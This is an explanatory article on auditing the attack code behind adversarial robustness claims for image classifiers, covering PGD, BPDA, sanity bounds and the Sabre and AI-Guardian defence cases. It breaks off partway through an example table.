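# Auditing the code behind adversarial robustness claims before publication

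## What a robustness claim says, and why bugs inflate it

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, within stated limits, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The model is usually an image classifier. For example, a slight change to the pixels of a handwritten 7 can make the model answer 0, even though any person would still read it as a 7. For more than a decade researchers have proposed defences, which are models or additions to models meant to keep giving the right answer. A paper that proposes a defence normally reports how accurate the model stays when the paper's own authors attack it. That figure depends on the attack code as much as on the defence. Auditing the evaluation means checking, ideally before publication, that the attack was strong enough and correct enough to support what readers will conclude from the figure.

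### The parts of a claim

Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, gives the typical form of a claim: the defence is 95% accurate on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, under a max-norm attack of size 0.3. The 0.3 is the perturbation budget, written ε, the largest change the attacker may make. The max norm (or ℓ∞ norm) measures the distance between an original image x and a changed image x′ by the largest change to any single pixel value:

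$$\|x'-x\|_\infty=\max_i |x'_i-x_i|\le\varepsilon$$

Pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white. With ε = 0.3, the attacker may brighten a black pixel to 0.3 or darken a white one to 0.7, and may change every pixel at once. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a common ε is 8/255, about 0.03.

The budget is part of a threat model, which states the goals, knowledge and powers of the attacker the defence should withstand. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that without a threat model, a claim can often be contradicted either by no experiment or by any experiment. An untargeted attack seeks any wrong answer, while a targeted attack seeks a particular one. Defence papers generally test against untargeted attacks because, as *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues,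 2020) explains, a model that resists them also resists targeted attacks. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model and the defence, while a black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs. Most of the claims discussed here are white-box claims.

Robustness results are reported as attack success rate or robust accuracy, which have different denominators. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, define attack success rate over the inputs that the model originally classified correctly, and robust accuracy over the full test set. A model with 80% clean accuracy (accuracy without an attack) and a 50% attack success rate therefore has a robust accuracy of 40%, not 50%.

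Jung and Szyller also separate empirical claims, which rest on attacks that failed, from certified claims, which rest on a proof that no change within a given radius alters the prediction. One counterexample refutes a certified claim. An empirical claim of 95% robust accuracy already allows for failure on 5% of images, so refuting it takes a better attack, under the same threat model, that leaves far fewer images correctly classified.

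### How an attack searches

An attack needs a quantity to push up. This is usually the loss L(f(x), y), which grows as the output of the model f on input x moves away from the correct label y. Carlini and colleagues give the worst-case loss as one common definition of robustness:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x':\,\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(f(x'),y)\Big]$$

Adversarial training aims to minimize the highest loss that any permitted change to an image can produce, averaged over images. It does this by training the model on adversarial examples made during training. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) put the method in this form, and it remains the usual baseline for judging new defences.

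The simplest way to look for the maximum is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows for each pixel whether brightening or darkening raises the loss, and moves every pixel by the full budget in that direction:

$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\big)$$

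Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x} L(f(x^{t}),y))\big)$$

The projection Π returns the image to the allowed set after each step. For the max norm, it clips every pixel to within ε of its original value, and then to the valid range from 0 to 1. With ε = 0.3, a pixel that started at 0.9 can end anywhere between 0.6 and 1.0.

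A model can have a higher loss on an image it classifies correctly than on one it gets wrong. Suppose one permitted change to an image leaves a ten-class model 30% confident in the correct class, with the rest spread evenly at about 8% each. The model is still right, and the usual cross-entropy loss is −ln 0.30, or 1.20. Another change leaves 45% on the correct class and 55% on a single wrong one, which makes the model wrong with a loss of only 0.80. An attack that keeps the image with the highest loss would keep the first image and discard the one that fools the model. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) makes the general point that maximising a stand-in for the error can fail to produce an adversarial example even when the optimisation is perfect.

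More often the optimisation is far from perfect, and a few terms for this recur throughout the literature.

Gradient masking occurs when a model or its code produces gradients that do not lead to adversarial examples, even though such examples exist. Rounding pixel values is a simple cause. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives PGD no direction to step in.

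Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) handles such components. The attack runs the component unchanged when computing the model's output, but replaces it with a simple, smooth function when computing the gradient. If the component returns something close to its input, as rounding or denoising does, the substitute can be the identity function.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with defences that make random choices, such as resizing each image by a random amount. A gradient from one random draw may be useless for the next, so the attack averages gradients over many draws.

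Researchers design an adaptive attack against the particular defence under test, after asking what makes that defence work and how to get round it. Adaptive attacks often use BPDA and EOT. AutoAttack, which combines four strong attacks with fixed settings, is not adaptive in this sense. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* and proposed it as a minimum test for any new defence.

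### Why the measured figure is an upper bound

For n test images, true robust accuracy is

$$R=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{x':\,\|x'-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathbf 1[f(x')=y_i]$$

The bracket is 1 when the model is right and 0 when it is wrong, so an image counts only if the model is right on every permitted version of it. Nobody can check them all. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and at a budget of 8/255 each can take up to 17 settings, which makes something like 10³⁷⁸⁰ versions of a single picture. An attack A examines a few of these and returns one, A(xᵢ). The measured figure is

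$$R_A=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[f(A(x_i))=y_i]$$

If A(xᵢ) stays within the budget, it is one of the candidates in the minimum, so each term of the first sum is at most the matching term of the second, and R ≤ R_A. Papers call both quantities "robust accuracy". *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) traces the term to Mądry and colleagues and defines it as accuracy under a PGD attack, which is the measured figure, R_A.

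Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, contrast adversarial evaluation with ordinary testing in terms of risk, or average loss. The loss on a held-out test set is an unbiased estimate of the loss on new data. It can be too high or too low, and more data shrinks the error. Measured adversarial risk is biased downwards, and more data does not reduce that bias. They call the gap between true and measured risk the model's obscurity to the attack, and it varies enormously. Their stronger attack cut the accuracy of PixelDefend, a CIFAR-10 defence, from 75% to below 10% but barely changed the 47% originally reported for adversarial training, a difference readers could not have predicted from the two original figures.

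### Which way bugs push the score

In an ordinary accuracy test most bugs do visible damage. Load the colour channels in the wrong order, or shift the labels by one row, and accuracy drops, in the second case to about 10% on ten balanced classes. The researcher sees a bad number and goes looking for the cause. (Test images that leak into the training set are the well-known exception.)

The same sort of carelessness in an attack makes the defence look better. A wrong sign, a step size that is too small, a gradient lost in a rounding operation or a loop that stops early all make the search worse, so it finds fewer adversarial examples and the measured robust accuracy rises. Researchers are hoping for this result, so nothing prompts them to look further. Carlini and colleagues remark that attacks very often fail only because someone made a correctable error in applying them. *Cutting through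 buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) showed that correcting one line of code reduced the robust accuracy of Sabre, a defence accepted at a leading security conference in 2024, to 0%.

Suppose a defended model classifies all 1,000 test images correctly when nobody attacks. A correctly implemented attack makes it misclassify 950 of them, so the attack success rate is 95% and the robust accuracy is 5%. If the attack's step size is far too small and it succeeds on only 100 images, the same model's measured robust accuracy is 90%. That figure is still a valid upper bound, but it is useless, and readers will take it for an estimate. Error bars would not reveal the error, because they reflect only sampling error, which is about two points either side for 1,000 images. A larger test set would only narrow the interval around the wrong number.

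A second attack does help if the code scores each image separately and counts it as robust only when it survives every attack. Under this rule, an extra attack can never raise the score, however bad it is. With both attacks run on this model, at most 50 images survive. If the faulty attack succeeds on 10 of the 50 images that the correct attack missed, the bound tightens from 5% to 4%.

Some bugs have the opposite effect and make the defence look weaker than it is. If the code omits the projection, or uses a budget of 8 instead of 8/255, the attack makes changes that the threat model forbids. The same happens if the code allows pixel values outside the valid range. Carlini and colleagues hold that a success outside the stated threat model may be useful research but does not break the defence. These bugs are much easier to catch than bugs that inflate robustness, because a successful attack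 produces an altered image that anyone with the model can check by measuring its distance from the original and running the classifier once. A failed attack leaves no such evidence. An over-strong attack does lasting harm when it is used on the baseline, because understating the older defence's robustness makes the new one look like a bigger advance.

### How often published figures have failed

Many published robustness claims have failed under later testing. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, circumvented seven of nine defences from one leading conference, six of them completely. Tramèr and colleagues later circumvented all thirteen defences they selected. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. The drop was often modest, but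 it exceeded 10% for 13 models. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

These counts are not a failure rate for the whole field, because people who re-test defences choose which ones to attack. The nine come closest to one, because Athalye and colleagues took every defence at that conference that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Coding bugs were not always to blame. Many of the original attacks ran as intended but were too weak, and readers can't tell from the published score alone whether an attack was buggy or weak. Adversarial training is the main defence to have survived re-testing. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still lists it as empirically robust, with the reservations that it scales poorly to large models and does not carry over from one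 threat model to another.

### The 2019 guide

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* is the closest thing the field has to a common checklist. It replaced a shorter web page, Carlini (2018), *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*. Its nine authors, at Google Brain, MIT and the University of Tübingen, include Carlini and Athalye, who had broken many defences, and Mądry and Tsipras, who had built the one that lasted. The nine wrote it for researchers who build defences and for the readers and reviewers who judge them. They meant it to be a living document, open to changes from others, and the version in general use dates from 18 February 2019.

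The checks come in three tiers. "Common severe flaws" can be enough to discredit a claim. They include having no precise threat model, no adaptive attack, no released code or trained model, or an attack success rate that doesn't rise with the attack budget. "Common pitfalls" matter for many defences but not all, such as failing to average over a defence's randomness or not checking whether doubling the attack steps would fool the model on more images. "Special-case pitfalls" apply more narrowly, such as failing to test a newly invented attack on models already known to be weak.

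Carlini and colleagues stress that the list is neither necessary nor sufficient. A worthless defence could pass every item, and adversarial training, among the strongest defences they knew, does not pass them all. They included each item because they knew of several broken evaluations in which that check would have exposed the flaw. Croce and Hein found that researchers who tried to follow the list could still get the evaluation wrong.

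### Who can check what

The researchers who developed a defence are by far the best placed to audit it. They have the paper, the code, the trained model and the logs, and they can change any line and rerun the attack the same afternoon.

A reviewer may have only the paper, which is enough to spot figures that no correct evaluation could produce and to see which attacks are missing, but not to find a sign error in the code.

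An outside researcher can check whatever the authors release, if it runs. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues selected 211 varied defence papers with public code but could get the code working for only 46, mostly because of outdated libraries and missing instructions. They note that this does not make the other papers wrong. The trained model matters as much as the code, because without it the researcher must train a new one, and the authors can reply that the attack broke a different model. Few people take on this work. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues counted one re-evaluation paper for every ten papers that proposed defences, though a single re-evaluation often covers eight or more defences.

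## The Sabre case: four versions of the code, each broken by a small change

*Sabre* (Diallo and Patras, 2024), a paper for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), presents a defence of the same name that cleans up an image before it reaches a classifier. In the first of two preprocessing stages, a spectral filter separates the parts of the image that change slowly from pixel to pixel, such as a patch of clear sky, from those that change quickly, such as edges and grain, and removes some of them. A neural network then reconstructs an image from what remains, which goes to an adversarially trained classifier. The filter is meant to discard most of the adversarial noise while keeping the shape of a digit or a dog.

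Diallo and Patras claim that Sabre withstands white-box attackers on several kinds of data and closes the gap between accuracy on ordinary inputs and accuracy under attack. That would be a large advance, because adversarial training normally sacrifices some accuracy on ordinary inputs for robustness. Some of the paper's figures are impossible for any defence, which led Carlini to look at the code.

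The paper also states repeatedly that Sabre is differentiable from end to end. For an attacker this is good news. Write T for the preprocessor and z = T(x) for the cleaned image. The chain rule gives the gradient that PGD needs:

$$\nabla_x L = J_T(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_z L$$

The last factor measures how the loss changes with each pixel of the cleaned image. The Jacobian, J_T, measures how each cleaned pixel changes with each original pixel. If T really is differentiable, ordinary software computes both factors exactly, and PGD can attack the whole system without any special technique. Yet in all four versions of the code, PGD moved in an unhelpful direction or did not move at all.

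### An unneeded BPDA wrapper

In the code that Diallo and Patras first released, this line connected the preprocessor to the classifier:

```
self.transform = BPDAWrapper(lambda x, lambda_r: model.transform(x, lambda_r).float())
```

Here `model.transform` is Sabre's preprocessor, and `BPDAWrapper` applies BPDA to all of it. The line doesn't specify a substitute for the gradient, so by the usual convention the gradient passes straight through, as if J_T were the identity matrix. PGD then behaves as though the preprocessor returned every image unchanged.

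The identity is a sensible substitute for rounding, which changes each pixel slightly without affecting its neighbours, but it can be a bad one for a filter, which mixes pixels. A much simpler filter than Sabre's might replace each of two neighbouring pixels with their average. Suppose the loss rises by 3 for each unit of brightness in the left filtered pixel and falls by 1 for each unit in the right one. With the identity substitute and a budget of 0.3, the attack brightens the left original pixel by 0.3 and darkens the right one by 0.3, which leaves the average and the loss unchanged. The true gradient is (3 − 1)/2 = 1 for each original pixel, because each one affects both filtered pixels. With that gradient, PGD would brighten both original pixels by 0.3, raising the average by 0.3 and the loss by 0.6.

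Carlini deleted the BPDA wrapper from that line so that PGD used the true gradient, and Sabre's robust accuracy fell to 0%. The edit changed the gradient used in the attack but not the defence itself. BPDA runs a component exactly as written on the forward pass, so the model gives the same answer to every image with or without the wrapper. A reader who knew that Sabre was supposed to be differentiable could have questioned the line without running the code, since BPDA is meant for non-differentiable components.

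The classifier ended up at 0% despite adversarial training, a method that has held up under a lot of re-testing. But adversarial training is only as good as the attack that supplies its examples. If Sabre's training examples came through the same wrapper, the classifier was trained against an attack that barely worked.

The release did not include a pretrained model, so the 0% was measured on a Sabre model built with the code, not on the model behind the published tables.

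### A rounding step with a misleading gradient

When Carlini reported the bug, Diallo and Patras replied that their initial release had been incomplete, and they released a new version. It contained a rounding step, in a function called `precision_blend`, that the paper does not describe. The code chooses the number of decimal places d from the perturbation budget:

$$d=\max\Big(\min\big(-\lfloor\log_{10}(1.25\,\varepsilon)\rfloor-1,\;1\big),\;0\Big)$$

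The formula rounds pixels to one decimal place when the attacker's budget, ε, is below 0.08, and to whole numbers when it is 0.08 or more. If ε is 0, the code skips rounding. The defence therefore takes the attacker's budget as one of its own settings. If an evaluation passes each budget it tests to the defence, the model changes at 0.08, so a curve of accuracy against ε does not describe a single fixed model.

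Rounding affects the two image sets very differently. At the usual MNIST budget of 0.3, rounding to whole numbers turns every pixel black or white, which is called binarisation. A black pixel raised to 0.3 rounds back to 0, and a white one darkened to 0.7 rounds back to 1. Only pixels that start between 0.2 and 0.8 can be pushed across the midpoint, and MNIST digits are mostly pure black and white, with some grey along the edges of the strokes. Binarisation therefore blocks much of the attack, regardless of the rest of the defence.

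CIFAR-10 photographs have pixels all along the scale from 0 to 1. At a budget of 8/255, Sabre rounds each pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.1. An attacker can push 160 of the 256 possible pixel values across a rounding boundary, and each pixel that crosses changes by 0.1, more than three times the budget. The rounding completely protects the other 96 values, but because it enlarges the attacker's change on well over half of the scale, there is no reason to expect much robustness from it.

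These sums assume exact rounding. The code actually used a smooth imitation of it, `diff_round`, which has a gradient that PGD can follow. The trouble is that the gradient is misleading. The slope at a pixel's present value is a poor guide to what will happen when the pixel moves by the whole budget, because what matters then is whether it crosses a boundary. Carlini's repair was to put in a BPDA wrapper, this time around the rounding alone:

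```
x = BPDAWrapper(lambda x: self.diff_round(x, decimals=precision))(x)
```

PGD now used a straight-through gradient for the rounding and the true gradient for the rest of the preprocessor. The original evaluation's use of BPDA had done harm, but the new evaluation left it out where it was needed.

On MNIST the attack succeeded on only 21% of inputs, but the reported rate for binarisation alone is lower still, at 13%. Binarisation is a one-line preprocessing step, to which Sabre adds a spectral filter and a reconstruction network. The eight-point gap is not a precise comparison, because the two figures come from different attacks on different models, but it provides no evidence that Sabre's own components add any robustness to what binarisation supplies.

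According to Carlini, Diallo and Patras responded to the second attack by saying that the fix in the new version was also incomplete and needed a further adjustment to work on CIFAR-10.

They also said the paper had not mentioned rounding because conference papers are short and they did not consider the omitted details fundamental to the method. Carlini objected that if rounding was unnecessary, the defence should have withstood attack without it, and if it was necessary, the paper should have described it. A component can add a few points without being the main idea. On MNIST, however, the code without rounding fell to 0%, so unless some other change in the new release was responsible, rounding supplied practically all the robustness that remained.

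### From late March to the conference

Carlini sent Diallo and Patras the attack on the rounding version around late March 2024, about six weeks before going public. Over those weeks he emailed them six times to ask for the further adjustment, a description of it, or the place in the paper that described it. He then approached the conference's programme chairs, but several exchanges with them produced nothing new.

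On 6 May 2024, two weeks before the conference, Carlini published a blog post and the first version of a paper about the two breaks. The IEEE programme (2024) lists Sabre in the "ML Defenses II" session on the afternoon of 21 May. By then, the public had a paper whose released code had fallen to 0% robust accuracy, a revised version with an undescribed component, and a promise of a fix that nobody outside the project could test.

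The fix came within a week of the conference. Carlini's post gives two dates for the update, 27 May and 28 May, and he submitted a revised paper on 27 May.

### Full discretisation with no gradient

The new code was a patch of about 300 lines. It replaced the smooth approximation of rounding with full discretisation, which rounds every pixel to one of a fixed set of levels. Carlini reports that the original paper did not document these changes either.

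This exact rounding removes the misleading slope, but its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and the chain rule multiplies everything else by that zero. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD never leaves its starting point, no matter how many steps it takes. If it starts from the original image, the reported "accuracy under attack" is accuracy on untouched images. If it starts from a random point within the budget, the figure is accuracy under random noise.

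Carlini commented out one line, the discretisation, while the attack searched for adversarial examples. Robust accuracy fell to 0% again.

A white-box attacker may use any method to find an image, so it is fair to switch off part of the defence and search on the simplified copy. The attack succeeds only if the finished image stays within the budget and fools the complete defence, with discretisation switched back on.

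This method was also cruder than the one that had worked on the smooth rounding. With the line commented out, the attack omits the discretisation even from the forward pass, so it optimises images for a slightly different model. Those images could easily have stopped working once the discretisation was restored. They kept working, which suggests that the discretisation had been preventing PGD from finding adversarial examples while doing almost nothing to stop those examples from fooling the model.

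### No discretisation, and an attack that ran backwards

By 1 July 2024, when Carlini last revised his paper, there was a fourth version of the code, with no discretisation. In principle, it matched the Sabre paper's description of a preprocessor with a usable gradient throughout. This time the obstacle to attacking it was not a missing gradient.

Carlini broke it by changing the step size in the attack's PGD update from α to −α, so the attack moved every pixel in the opposite direction to the one the supplied gradient indicated.

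Reversing the sign of PGD's steps should make the attack fail if the gradient is correct. A small step of size α along the sign of the gradient raises the loss by about α times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. A step in the opposite direction lowers the loss by about the same amount, which makes the model more sure of the right answer. So if the reversed attack succeeds and the normal one fails, the gradient that PGD receives cannot be the correct gradient of the loss it is supposed to raise. Most likely, PGD had been moving images towards their correct labels, so running it for longer would make the defence look better.

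A change of sign is also harder to dispute than the earlier repairs. Someone might question whether BPDA is the right tool for a particular component, or whether commenting out a line gives a fair picture of the defence. But reversing the step leaves the defence, the budget and the gradient code unchanged, and requires no new technique or extra computation.

### Which code produced the published figures?

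The defence's history is clearer than that of its experiments, because there are two conflicting accounts of the code that produced the paper's tables. Diallo and Patras said that their initial release was incomplete and offered the rounding version as the correction, which implies that the paper's experiments used some form of discretisation that the initial release left out. But the last version has no discretisation. If that version represents the original experiments, they did not use discretisation, and the two releases in between added something that was never part of the published defence.

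The explanation that the release was incomplete is still worth taking seriously. Researchers often tidy up their code before publishing it, and parts go missing. Carlini accepts this and says that code is allowed to be buggy, especially after a clean-up. An incomplete release would also explain the strange BPDA wrapper. If the private code contained a rounding step, there was a good reason to use BPDA, and deleting that step for the release would have left the wrapper without a purpose.

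This explanation has two problems. First, even if a rounding step was present, the wrapper should have gone around only that step. It went around the entire preprocessor, so it also hid the true gradient of the filter and the reconstruction network. An evaluation with the wrapper there would have been weak with or without the rounding. Second, a rounding step is hard to reconcile with the paper's repeated statement that Sabre is differentiable from end to end. A smooth approximation of rounding would be technically consistent with that statement, but then BPDA was unnecessary by the paper's own account.

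The pretrained model would have settled much of this. With the weights behind the published tables and the matching code, an outside researcher could reproduce the reported accuracy and then run a corrected attack on the same model. Without them, Diallo and Patras can say that each break concerned the wrong version, and nobody else can show which version was the right one. Carlini's results therefore refute the released implementations and their accompanying evaluations, but they do not strictly prove that no private version of Sabre ever did better.

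That defence is weak, though, because a published claim of robustness needs an implementation that supports it, and the authors had four chances to provide one. The only substantial robustness that survived any of the reported repairs was on MNIST, where binarisation alone scored higher. Most of what the public knows about the correspondence comes from Carlini, who was a party to it, so the dates of the emails and the wording of the private replies rest largely on his account. But anyone with the releases can make the same code edits and run them, so that evidence doesn't depend on anyone's account.

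The bibliographic record for Diallo and Patras places the paper on pages 2901 to 2919 of the conference proceedings and lists no erratum. One may still exist, because such records do not always include corrections.

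## Checking reported numbers against what is possible

Carlini started looking into Sabre's code because of figures in the paper that any reader could have spotted. Checking such figures takes minutes and requires no code, trained model or knowledge of how the defence works. Every permitted attack gives an upper bound on true robust accuracy, R, so a reported figure is too high whenever a reader can name a permitted attack that lowers accuracy further than the one used to produce it. That attack is sometimes in the next row of the same table, or so simple that a reader can work out its result without running it.

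### The grey-image bound

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and an attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.5 (ε = 0.5 in the max norm). Every possible pixel value is within 0.5 of 0.5, so the attacker may replace every test image with the same plain grey image, with 0.5 at every pixel.

The model has to give g some label, say 3. Every test image that is not a 3 now has a permitted version that the model gets wrong, so only the 3s can still count as robust. If n_c of the n test images belong to class c, then

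$$R\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[f(g)=y_i]\;\le\;\max_c\frac{n_c}{n}$$

With ten equally common classes, the limit on accuracy is 10% for any model, defence or training method. Strictly, the limit is the share of the largest class, though Carlini and colleagues state it as the level of random guessing. MNIST's test set is slightly unbalanced, with 1,135 ones among 10,000 images, so a model that calls the grey image a 1 could in principle reach 11.35%. A defence that makes random choices does no better on average, because it receives the same image every time and cannot tell which digit it came from.

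The proof has some conditions that a reader should check before calling a figure impossible. Some software scales pixels from −1 to 1, in which case the grey-image bound applies only to budgets of 1 or more. The model must also classify every input. Some defences may refuse inputs that look suspicious, and if the paper counts a refusal as a success, the grey image doesn't prove that the figure is impossible.

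The limit also takes effect abruptly, since at ε = 0.49 binarisation would still recover a purely black-and-white digit perfectly. High accuracy at 0.49 is therefore possible, though it would be suspicious for most defences. At smaller budgets, the argument still applies to any two test images with different labels that lie within 2ε of each other, because the image halfway between them is a permitted version of both and the model cannot give it both labels.

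At ε = 1 the attacker can turn any image into any other, so R is zero unless the model gives every image the same label. Raising ε above 1 doesn't make the attack stronger, because the largest possible change to a pixel is from black to white or the reverse.

Other distance measures, such as the ℓ2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes), also have limits. For MNIST, Carlini and colleagues note that the median ℓ2 distance from a digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9. An attacker can always swap in that other image, so a paper cannot credibly report that fooling its model takes a median change larger than 9.

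### Figures that should come in order

Most other checks compare two reported figures. The unchanged image is always within the budget, and everything permitted at a small budget remains permitted at a larger one. For a fixed model and fixed test images it follows that

$$\text{clean accuracy}\;\ge\;R(\varepsilon_1)\;\ge\;R(\varepsilon_2)\qquad\text{whenever }\varepsilon_1<\varepsilon_2$$

A model's true robust accuracy cannot rise as the perturbation budget ε grows, but its measured accuracy can, because an attack searches afresh at each budget and may do worse at a larger one. If measured accuracy is 50% at ε = 0.1 and 60% at ε = 0.2, the second search missed adversarial images that the first one found. Those images are still allowed at 0.2, so the robust accuracy there is at most 50%. The comparison fails if the model changes with ε, as when researchers train a separate model for each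 budget.

FGSM should not beat PGD over a whole test set. When it does, according to Carlini and colleagues, the many-step attack is often incorrect. PGD with a single step of size ε from the original image is exactly FGSM, but PGD with many small steps may never reach the image that FGSM returns, so FGSM can beat it on a few images by luck.

A white-box attacker can also run any black-box attack or add random noise, so the best white-box result should be at least as good as the result from either. When a black-box attack does better in practice, the usual explanation is gradient masking, since many black-box attacks don't use the model's gradients.

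Comparing white-box and black-box attacks is most useful image by image. Suppose a white-box attack fools a model on 700 of 1,000 images and a black-box attack fools it on 500, including 150 that the white-box attack missed. The white-box attack has the higher success rate, as it should, but counting only the images on which both attacks fail cuts the robust accuracy from 30% to 15%. Carlini and colleagues expect a sound evaluation to have very few images on which only the black-box attack succeeds, and they advise looking at what those images have in common. Readers cannot do this with only the averages, which is a good reason for papers to publish results for each image.

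The last check is whether the attack succeeds every time once the allowed change is large enough. It should, because with no limit the attacker can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the success rate against the size of the allowed change until the rate reaches 100%. The size at which accuracy should collapse depends on the images. People can often still read an MNIST digit under max-norm noise of 0.3, while noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 photographs unrecognisable.

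These checks differ in what a failure proves. If a paper reports 60% robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 on ten balanced classes, the claim is false for any possible model. A curve of robust accuracy that rises with ε is also false as a whole, though some of its points may be right. However, it is possible for PGD to leave 60% accuracy and FGSM to leave 50%. Both are valid upper bounds, and a model whose true robust accuracy is 50% could produce them. This result shows that the PGD run was weak and that a better one might lower accuracy further.

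### Sabre's figures and the replies

Sabre's paper has a chart of accuracy on MNIST against the size of the max-norm change, up to ε = 0.5. Carlini gives the charted accuracy at ε = 0.5 as over 60% in a blog post but about 92.66% in a paper on breaking Sabre. Only checking the published chart can show which figure is closer, but the objection holds either way because both are above the limit of 11.35%.

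Diallo and Patras replied that a theoretical bound does not mean an attack will actually find the image in question. This is true of attacks in general. PGD is not guaranteed to find anything, and 92.66% may be an accurate record of what happened when the program ran. But this case requires no search, because the attack is to return a grey square, which takes one line of code and no access to the model. The reply explains how the figure could have come about, but in doing so concedes that the figure describes the attack more than the defence. Sabre's claim was about white-box attackers, who could certainly use a grey square.

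The results on speech commands, which are short recordings of spoken words, have a different fault. According to Carlini, Sabre's paper reports these accuracies:

| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clean recordings | 83.57% |
| Under FGSM | 91.21% |
| Under PGD, two results | 95.40% and 95.68% |

The blog post gives a single figure of 94% accuracy under attack, the average of the three attacked results. All three are higher than clean accuracy, and both PGD results are higher than the FGSM result, even though PGD is supposed to be the stronger attack.

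The model gets 16.43% of clean recordings wrong. If the figures all refer to the same recordings, the model went from wrong to right on at least 12.11% of them under the last attack, so the attack corrected nearly three quarters of its mistakes. An attack that pushed inputs towards their correct labels, like the one in Sabre's fourth release, would produce this pattern, but nobody has shown that the published results came from such code.

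Diallo and Patras explained the higher accuracy by saying that the defence removes noise from its inputs. This explanation is odd because the defence also processes the clean recordings, so the clean accuracy of 83.57% should already include any benefit it brings. Removing all of an attacker's noise would only bring accuracy back to that level.

Carlini's answer works even if the explanation is true. An attack is allowed to return its input unchanged, and this attack, written attack(x) = x, leaves accuracy at 83.57%, more than seven points lower than any attack in the table does. On the paper's own evidence, Sabre's robust accuracy on speech was therefore at most 83.57%, and the three attacks contributed nothing to the estimate.

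### The 2023 defence

Carlini's post also criticises a defence from the previous year's IEEE S&P. Carlini (2023) raises the same objections to AI-Guardian by name in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, so AI-Guardian is the defence in question. Zhu, Zhang and Chen (2023), in *AI-Guardian*, proposed adding a secret pattern to every input and training the model so that the pattern overrides an attacker's changes. They report that this cut the average attack success rate from 97.3% to 3.2% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.9%.

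The charts in the paper extend to distortion budgets that make no sense. According to Carlini's 2023 paper, they show attacks succeeding less than 30% of the time at a max-norm distortion of 2.0, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. The blog post gives about 30% at 2.5. The discrepancy doesn't matter, because any budget of 1 or more lets the attacker replace the image with any other. The defence's secret pattern doesn't prevent this. If someone submits an ordinary picture of a 1 in place of a 7, the defence should classify it as a 1, which counts as a successful attack.

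The reported success rates also sometimes fall when the attack has a larger budget, which should not happen. On MNIST, AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, succeeds 20% of the time at a budget of 0.75 but less than 10% of the time at 1.0. Carlini found several such reversals in every plot of one figure.

Zhu and colleagues also make a claim that is harder to classify, reporting that an attacker who can overwrite the central 90% of an image succeeds less than 15% of the time. Carlini's paper calls this exceptionally unlikely but not mathematically impossible, while the blog post calls it impossible. The paper's wording is right for images in general, since a model could in principle recognise a photograph from its outer edges. On MNIST, "impossible" is nearly justified because nearly all the digits lie entirely within the central 90%, surrounded by black, so an attacker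 who overwrites the centre can replace one digit with another.

### When a difference could be chance

Slow attacks often run on only a few hundred test images. If a fraction p of n randomly chosen images survives, the usual 95% interval is

$$p\;\pm\;1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 256 images and p = 0.5, the square root is 0.5/16, or 0.031, and the interval is 50% ± 6 points. It shrinks to about ± 3 points with 1,000 images and ± 1 point with 10,000. If a paper reports results for its defence on one set of 256 images and for the baseline on another, and both score near 50%, the difference is uncertain by almost 9 points either way, so a claimed improvement of 4 points would be very weak evidence that the defence is better.

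Sampling error can also explain an apparent reversal. Suppose PGD leaves 50% accuracy on 10,000 images, and a black-box attack leaves 46% on a random 256 of them. The smaller sample may simply contain harder images. When both attacks use the same images, sampling error can't be the explanation, because every image that only the black-box attack breaks is one that PGD definitely missed. Sampling error doesn't explain Sabre's speech results either. Even if the clean figure and the highest attacked figure came from separate sets of only 256 recordings, it would account for about 5 points of the 12-point gap between them.

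Small samples also affect the grey-image bound. In a random sample of 256 images from ten balanced classes, the largest class could easily make up 13%, so the bound must be calculated from the sample actually used. A percentage from a small sample must also correspond to a whole number of correct images. With 256 images, 121 correct is 47.3% and 122 correct is 47.7%, so a single run cannot give 47.5%.

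### A table with faults in it

Suppose a paper claims 63% robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 for an image classifier with ten classes and pixel values from 0 to 1. The classifier has 88.0% clean accuracy and must assign a class to every image. Every figure comes from a single run of the same model on the same 500 images, 50 from each class.

| Attack | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 |
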